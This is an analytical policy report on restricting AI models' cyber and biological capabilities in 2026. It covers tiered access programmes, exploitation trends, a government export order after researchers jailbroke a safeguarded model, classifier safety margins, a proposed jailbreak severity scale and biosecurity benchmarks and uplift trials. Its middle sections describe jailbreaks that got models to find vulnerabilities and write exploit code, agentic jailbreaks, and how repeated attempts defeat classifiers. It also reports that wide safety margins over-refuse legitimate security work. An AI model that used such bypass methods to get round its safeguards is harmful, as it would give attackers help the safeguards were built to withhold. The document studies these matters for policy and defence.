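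The example also overlooks that publishing a patch starts another race. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program, find the flaw and attack anyone who hasn't updated. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) describes a flaw in BeyondTrust software that an AI research agent found on its own. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

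IAPS cites figures showing that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The latest figure probably exaggerates the fall, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 can't be in the average yet. Data from the security company Rapid7 also show very short delays, with 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 beginning within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). At these speeds, an organization that patches its equipment every three months installs the fix after attacks have begun, however early the vendor found the flaw.

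### Two ways of tiering access

Developers have mostly settled on tiered access as a compromise, hoping to keep much of the benefit to defenders while giving attackers little extra help. Admitting a group makes sense if the value of its defensive work outweighs the risk that a member misuses or leaks the model.

Anthropic chose Project Glasswing's members mainly by the importance of their software. In April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations also got access. Besides the $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June, it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack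 on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic said that before a general release it needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to let defenders work. On June 2, it wrote that it did not have them and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools. The 200 or so members of its restricted-access programme were at most about 0.1% of that number. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 went on general release a week later, its safeguards sent some security requests, including some legitimate ones, to an older model. The general release therefore gave the public only part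 of the new model's usefulness for defence.

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber relies more on checking who the user is. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explained that a request to find vulnerabilities in some code may come from its owner or from a thief, and the wording alone can't show which. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the program would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Only the highest tiers were to get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

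The tiers can differ greatly. By August, OpenAI was offering this kind of access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results for a set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Users in the lower tier, Blue, could get 2.0% completed, and users in the upper tier, Red, could get 95.0% completed by a specialized model. Blue is meant for common defensive jobs such as reviewing code, so it is of little use to someone whose job is to test whether a flaw is exploitable.

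Identity checks don't show what someone will do with access, and a wider programme gives thieves more accounts to steal. In September, OpenAI began requiring individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, largely because of the risk of theft. Anthropic's smaller group was easier to supervise, but it couldn't search all the software that other people depend on. The two approaches have since grown closer. In October, Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and moved Glasswing's members into the highest.

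Anthropic has also tried giving defenders a model's results without direct access to the model. According to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They can't instruct the model themselves, so they can't ask it for an exploit. This removes much of the danger, though a list of flaws in widely used open-source code would still help an attacker who had gained access to a customer's account.

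### Complaints about who is left out

Ten days after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that fifty companies could not replace the whole research community's expertise. Models do best on software like that in their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and probably do worse on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks' systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks, so Schneier and Lie wanted access for academics and specialists who could do the same for defence. They also objected that a private company was deciding whose infrastructure to protect first. A reader replied that they had not mentioned the risk of wider distribution, which would grow once professors shared the model with their graduate students.

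IAPS noted that large industrial equipment makers, such as Siemens and Rockwell, seemed to be missing, and that outsiders could not tell how much of the support reached open-source maintainers. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and few independent researchers would spend thousands of dollars to report flaws to a project that pays little or nothing for them.

Smaller security companies also have a commercial grievance, because a vendor with access may be able to build products that its competitors can't match. Organizations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge for models they describe as too dangerous for general use. This gives them a financial interest in deciding who is trustworthy, though it doesn't make the danger less real.

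The developers have responded mainly by giving more people access and subsidizing some of them. Anthropic's June expansion covered several of the missing industries, and in August it offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment to subsidized access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, small banks and open-source maintainers. By then, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces.

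The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* doubted that the scheme solves the problem, because a rural water authority with a better scanner "still has the same two engineers". OpenAI had not given a list price, so the size of the discount was unclear, and the scheme puts one company's models in essential services. The shortage of engineers is the most serious objection, given how slowly defenders patch. OpenAI's training and hands-on help only partly address it, since someone still has to install the fixes.

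Individuals remain at a disadvantage. The October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* limit independent researchers and maintainers who apply on their own to the lowest tier. Under OpenAI's more generous rules, both Blue and Red are open to approved individuals.

Project Glasswing has included some organizations outside the United States. The Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organization based in Europe, was a member from the start, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026), a notice for a financial-industry webinar. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had received access. But Anthropic reviews every new applicant for its highest tier together with the US government, and it may refuse an organization if local law could compel that organization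 to hand over access. The June export order had already shown that the US government could cut off foreign users within days. Anthropic says it is working with the government to admit more organizations abroad, but that gives a foreign bank little assurance that its access will last.

### Whether attacks rose in 2026

In April, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which many people considered a match for Mythos Preview. If public access to such a model were catastrophic, the effects should have started to appear within months. In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many in cybersecurity had reacted calmly. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the research company VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered vulnerabilities.

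According to Greig, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about two-thirds higher. Monthly disclosures of new vulnerabilities more than doubled over the same eight months, from 5,045 to 10,740.

Talos found a similar pattern in October. Published vulnerabilities were up 105% on the year before, while additions to the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities were up 37%. Microsoft's October release alone covered 1,415 vulnerabilities, of which attackers had exploited one. The number of vulnerabilities exploited is a better guide to harm than the share exploited. That share fell by about a third, but this doesn't show that defenders are winning, because AI-assisted searches have added to the total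 thousands of flaws that attackers may never have bothered to exploit.

Even that number is a rough guide. The catalogue counts each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one company or ten thousand. It also lags, because officials add a flaw only after they have evidence of an attack. Some of the rise would probably have happened without the new models. CrowdStrike had already counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS.

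Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI at all. Townsend (2026) reports in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* that Rapid7 saw AI use in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. The true share could be higher. In May, Google described the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the clues to AI use included textbook formatting and a severity score the model had made up. The criminals' mistakes probably spoiled the attack, and a more careful group would have removed the clues.

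Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that attackers gain little from such models, as Saxe would expect, or that Project Glasswing's members repaired the worst flaws in time while attackers had to manage without the model, as Anthropic would expect. The data are more informative about where the harm came from. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, not to a large increase in new zero-days, and think AI may be helping attackers analyse patches. Many public models can probably do that already, so installing patches sooner would do more to prevent this kind of attack than withholding the most capable model.

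## Should the threshold apply to the model or to the model with its safeguards?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They shared one underlying model, but only Fable 5, the public version, had the strong safeguards. If a capability threshold applies to the underlying model, either both versions had crossed it or neither had. If it applies to the model with its safeguards, Mythos 5 could be above the threshold and Fable 5 below it, as long as the safeguards worked.

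In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic took the view that the threshold should apply to the model with its safeguards. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, but wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. Three days after the release, the US government acted on the belief that someone had already bypassed those safeguards.

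### From release to recall and back

On June 10, Anthropic proposed giving governments the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Around the same time, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

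Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. A person close to the White House told the news outlet Semafor that Amazon had reported the bypass to the government and that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had been in contact with officials. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Amazon did not confirm this.

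Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order on June 12. The order took effect immediately, applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The think tank CNAS, in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), called this the first use of such authority to restrict an AI model.

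On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Glasswing's foreign members and the public still had to wait. On June 30, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

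Anthropic presented the terms as its own commitments. It had worked with the government on a new classifier that blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. For future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised designated government partners early access to both the model and its safeguards, along with Anthropic staff to help with testing. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, share new safeguards with them for testing, and provide computing power for joint research. Some of these commitments continued existing work.

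Between June 12 and July 1, Anthropic changed the safeguards around Fable 5 but announced no change to the underlying model. If the government had based its decision on the underlying model's ability, it would have had no reason to let the public use it again. In practice, both sides applied the threshold for public release to the model with its safeguards, but they disagreed about how well those safeguards had to work.

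### Sacks's case for the order

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers and the administration's former AI czar, defended the order on X on June 13. He noted that Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public because of what it could do, and said the company had lobbied the government to regulate it as a cyberweapon. Fable 5 was built on the same model, so, he argued, only its guardrails kept the public from those abilities.

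Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails. The administration asked Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, officials also reasoned that foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done.

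Sacks was right that the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. If they fail completely, an attacker gets what Anthropic considers the best hacking model in the world. The same failure in a weaker competitor would give the attacker a less capable model, so it is reasonable to require stronger safeguards on Fable 5.

Sacks's argument is much less convincing about what the bypass had exposed. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards normally blocked, but that does not necessarily mean they had reached the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon would almost have to be serious, but he gave no evidence that the researchers had reached those abilities.

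### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and gave the researchers nothing new. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the single demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence that the output in the Amazon report was harmless, but weaker evidence that the technique is. If Haiku 4.5 could find the flaws, Fable 5 could not have shown exceptional ability by finding them. To learn whether the technique exposes such ability, someone would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its comparisons were for the flaws in the report.

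Anthropic also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. A June 2026 mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US standards agency NIST, supports this claim. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that Vassilev proved no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. The proof shows that a bypass always exists, but not how much time or money an attacker would need to find it.

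Because some bypass always exists, finding a minor one is weak evidence that a model's safeguards are poor. Suppose an official thinks Fable 5's safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that testers would find a minor bypass within three days 95% of the time if the safeguards are weak and 80% of the time if they are strong. If testers do find one in that time, the official's estimate that the safeguards are weak should rise from 50% to only about 54%. A universal jailbreak would be much stronger evidence, because testers would rarely find one so soon if the safeguards were strong.

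Anthropic overstated the effect of the government's standard when it warned that applying it to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." A government could apply the standard only to models whose abilities would be too dangerous for the public without safeguards, which would not affect most releases. The standard would still be demanding, since a developer could lose a product used by hundreds of millions of people over a minor finding.

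### Moussouris and Stamos on what Fable 5 did

Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read the research paper after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

By Moussouris's account, the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted flaws. She considered Fable 5's work ordinary repair. The researchers then had to take several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the patches. She told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended".

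Moussouris's main argument is that a model is much less useful to defenders if it can't help them test their fixes. Defenders often test a fix by checking whether an attack that used to succeed now fails. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence.

The new classifier showed that she was partly right. It blocked the technique almost completely, but Anthropic admitted that it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't tell how much defenders lost.

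Moussouris also had experience with export controls that covered too much. In 2013, the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software". The broad wording also covered researchers who reported vulnerabilities and teams that responded to attacks. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defensive work. The Fable 5 order was even broader in one respect, because it restricted two whole models regardless of use.

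Alex Stamos put the threshold at a later stage of an attack. He distinguished the proofs of concept that Fable 5 could write from autonomous attacks, which he told Axios only the Mythos models could carry out. This threshold is sensible because an attacker with a proof of concept still has to move through the victim's network and avoid notice. Defenders also need proofs of concept constantly, but few need a model that can carry out the rest of an attack on its own.

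But Stamos was describing Fable 5 with its safeguards on. The underlying model could carry out the whole attack, since it was also the model in Mythos 5. His line supports the release only if the safeguards reliably stop users from getting further than a proof of concept. An attacker could also take a proof of concept from Fable 5 and complete the attack with another model or by hand, so the line reduces but doesn't eliminate the help an attacker gets.

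### Where the accounts conflict

Accounts differ on how many groups had found a bypass. Anthropic mentions only the Amazon researchers, CyberScoop reports that officials were also alarmed by a claim from another researcher, and CNAS refers to Amazon and several other companies. Several independent bypasses in three days would be stronger evidence of weak safeguards than one.

It is also unclear what Anthropic refused to do. Sacks described a request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic wrote in its June 12 statement that the government had given it only verbal evidence, though it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It called the episode a misunderstanding. Both accounts could be largely true if officials asked for a fix and Anthropic saw nothing serious enough to justify one.

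A Semafor source gave a different reason for the order, saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company blocks access from China. The report would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take the other version away from vetted users abroad. If the suspicion was correct, the problem was Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have solved it.

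Some critics suspected a political motive. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon after a dispute over autonomous weapons, and had opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. Sacks denied any connection. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that export limits on AI models may sometimes be justified, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised serious questions about the government's reasons.

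The test results are easier to reconcile. Anthropic wrote that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. CNAS, citing the documentation Anthropic published with the model, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for single-exchange conversations within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked only on a limited range of requests. Even so, AISI's result was more worrying than the Amazon report as Moussouris described it, because agents can carry out many steps of an attack.

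In April, AISI had also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and the US government did not issue an export order against that model. Officials could argue that GPT-5.5's abilities were less dangerous. Anthropic could reply that a universal jailbreak of a somewhat weaker model is more useful to an attacker than a narrow jailbreak of a stronger one. Neither argument is decisive without a way to compare the risks from the two jailbreaks.

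According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards on Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department had restricted a model whose original safeguards its own experts later praised.

### What a safety margin costs

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. When a request falls inside the margin, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it, and the user is notified of the switch.

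Suppose people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one blocked request in a hundred would be harmful.

A wider margin might catch all 100 harmful requests but wrongly flag 3% of the rest. The developer would then block 29,997 harmless requests, 19,998 more than before, to stop one more harmful one. That could be worthwhile if the last request would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if any free model could have fulfilled it.

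The harmless requests that a cyber classifier blocks come disproportionately from people doing security work. Someone testing a bank's network is far more likely to trigger it than someone planning a holiday. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of a million harmless requests, and 20,000 of the million are legitimate security work. If nearly all the blocked requests are among those 20,000, security teams lose about half of theirs, which the 1% average would hide. Moussouris objects to "trigger-happy guardrails" for this reason, and points out that bugs don't disappear when a model's guardrails make them harder to find.

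After the relaunch, Anthropic published the categories its classifiers use:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, stealing data | Blocks it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Blocks it until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
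| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allows many requests but blocks a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, fixing simple or known flaws | Allows it, apart from mistakes |

Most of the Amazon finding, as Moussouris described it, belongs in Anthropic's low-risk and benign categories, which supports the company's claim that the researchers had reached only the safety margin. But the demonstration of an exploit looks closer to exploit building, which Anthropic lists as high-risk. Anthropic's best answer is that every model it tested could write the same code. That answer compares Fable 5 with other models, and Anthropic's list allows an exception on that basis for finding flaws but not for building exploits.

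The exception for finding flaws also widens as other models improve, because "widely available models" can then find more flaws and Anthropic can let Fable 5 look for them too. This helps defenders, but it gives the safeguards the same cumulative problem that marginal risk has.

Classifiers alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each harmful request has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker can open new accounts, but the example shows why Anthropic combines classifiers with monitoring, an approach it calls "defense in depth".

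One drawback of monitoring is that many companies don't want an AI developer to store their data. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was unpopular for that reason. In September, Anthropic introduced a system for businesses that automatically monitors for misuse without retaining data, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026).

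The cost of a successful attack is probably a better measure of safeguards than the share of requests they block. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers, compared four leading models under identical conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A regulator could set a minimum attack cost as the threshold for public release, and set it higher when the underlying model is more dangerous.

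The underlying model's abilities would still matter under such a rule. A thief who steals its weights, or an employee with the right access, can run it without the classifiers. Vetting can also fail. In April, outsiders used information from a data breach to reach Mythos while it was available only to selected organizations, according to Tom's Hardware. The best arrangement is therefore to base the requirements for protecting the model and the strength of its safeguards on the underlying model's ability, and then to test the model with its safeguards before public release. OpenAI did something similar when it rated Astra Critical and released it anyway.

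### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic could call the finding narrow and Sacks could call it serious, and they had no shared definition to test either claim against. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale that it had been developing with Project Glasswing's partners. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

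The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level. The assessor may raise that level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but may not lower it.

The four criteria would apply to the June finding roughly as follows.

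| Criterion | What earns a high score | The June finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes even experts well beyond the tools they already have | Zero, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Above zero, because it worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Turning the technique into an attack takes little effort or skill with AI models | Fairly low, because people had to do several steps by hand |
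| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Low while the report was confidential, higher once people described it in public |

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 without considering the other three criteria. The June finding would therefore get the lowest rating, and a government using the scale would have had little reason to withdraw the model. This result depends entirely on Anthropic's judgement that the gain was zero, which it based on testing other models on fairly easy flaws. If further tests had shown that the technique helped experts even slightly, the other three criteria would have counted too.

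Anthropic's own examples show how much a jailbreak's rating depends on what other tools can already do. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a widely shared prompt that switched off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would rate CJS-4. In another example, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used logging software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have rated well above zero. Today it would rate CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

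That makes sense for a flaw that everyone knows about and most companies have fixed, but it is less reassuring for a general ability such as building exploits. If another company released an equally capable model without safeguards, the jailbreak's rating would drop to zero even though attacks had become easier. Other marginal-risk rules have the same weakness.

Resilient Cyber makes a related complaint, based on experience with CVSS severity scores. For years, US government agencies used the scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although research had found that relying on severity alone was no better than picking flaws at random. The scores left out whether attackers were using a flaw and whether they could reach the system that contained it. Anthropic's scale similarly omits what a jailbroken model is connected to, so a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot could get the same rating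 as a jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems.

CNAS had proposed its own four criteria on June 26. They overlap with Anthropic's, but one of them, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also for a long task in which the model acts as an agent. This criterion would have distinguished AISI's result from a jailbreak that produced one harmful answer. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on several developers' models before anyone decided on a response. Under that process, officials would have had the comparison with other models before June 12, from a source other than Anthropic.

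Independence matters because a developer gains from a low rating. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software companies scoring their own vulnerabilities, and would prefer an independent body to maintain the scale. It suggests OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author has some stake in that project as a founding member, but the concern is reasonable after a dispute in which Anthropic supplied most of the public evidence about its own model.

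By November, the idea had spread beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. In June, Meserole listed the Forum's members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They include most of the leading American developers, but not the Chinese company behind Kimi K2.7.

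The Forum's system is still a proposal, and a shared scale would not oblige a developer to act on a high rating. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to his organization's findings but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for fixes and do not guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer researchers a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

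## Where experts draw the line for biological capability

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Users could still get help with cybersecurity tasks such as debugging code and installing patches. There are good reasons to be more cautious about biology than about software.

Open access helps defenders less in biology than in software. A company that learns how to exploit its own software can usually fix the flaw and send out an update, but a health ministry that learns how someone could make a pathogen still needs a vaccine or treatment, which someone then has to develop, test and manufacture. This lowers D, the harm defenders prevent, in the earlier rule (restrict if A > D + B). But B, the value of everything else people do with the model, may be larger. Anthropic sees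 biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, and much of that work resembles the dangerous kind. For example, makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

Mistakes in biology are also harder to reverse than mistakes in cybersecurity. A hospital can restore its computers from a backup, but an outbreak can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped. Evidence about biological risk also takes longer to gather. A model can finish a test attack on a simulated network within a day, but the largest laboratory trial of novices lasted eight weeks, and its tasks were only proxies for making a dangerous virus.

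### Help for novices and help for experts

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two biological thresholds, a lower one for helping novices with known weapons and a higher one for helping experts with new ones. The table summarizes the definitions in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one underlying model. "CB" stands for chemical and biological.

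| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Rating in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices in creating known severe threats | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention | GPT-6 Astra: High |
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help for people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: replacing the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | Mythos 5.1: CB-1 |

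Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has a misuse category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A developer can assign either rating in the table without proving that its model crosses the lower threshold. Evaluators often lack enough evidence to conclude either that a model has a capability or that it doesn't. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards called ASL-3, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). That July, OpenAI similarly treated a new product as High in biology while acknowledging in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" of the capability.

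More than a year after the ChatGPT agent launch, OpenAI still described Astra's High rating in biology as a precaution, whereas it settled its doubts about Astra in cybersecurity within weeks. In the summary of its card, Anthropic states that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold.

### Questions that most virologists get wrong

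The best-known biological benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets the question right only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so a random guess would succeed at most about one time in 16. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%.

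Models passed that level some time ago. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading model did better than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. In September 2026, Astra scored 56% in OpenAI's test and Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in Anthropic's.

These scores are good evidence that the models know things that working virologists often don't, but they are less useful for judging danger. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another high-scoring model, notes that the VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The test also no longer separates the leading models. When Anthropic updated the software that runs it, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56%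 to 59%, which reversed their order.

OpenAI uses the VCT questions as one of four tests for its High threshold, and Astra passed three of them. It failed a test on correcting published laboratory procedures, scoring 41% when it needed 54% to match the top fifth of 19 scientists. One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra correctly answered 63% of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, below the 80% expert standard. OpenAI then assumed the worst and counted every refusal as correct, since a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, which raised the score to 90%. Astra refused about 16 questions and would have needed to answer ten of them correctly to reach 80%. Testing a version trained not to refuse would show more directly how many it could answer, and OpenAI did use such a version in its tests for Critical.

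### Trials on paper and on screen

An uplift trial compares people who work with a model to people who work without it. Anthropic ran such trials on planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues write that the notable uplift it found contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier uplift studies for being tiny, with as few as eight to ten participants, and for testing one model at a time.

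A study by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. Only ten people completed all the written and multiple-choice tasks, but the difference between the two groups of novices is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

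The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices evidently missed some of the information the models could provide, because they asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers.

Developers also ask specialists to plan a catastrophic attack with a model's help and then rate how much the model contributed. Anthropic's scale runs from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Chemistry experts disagreed about whether it helped at all. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0.

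### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

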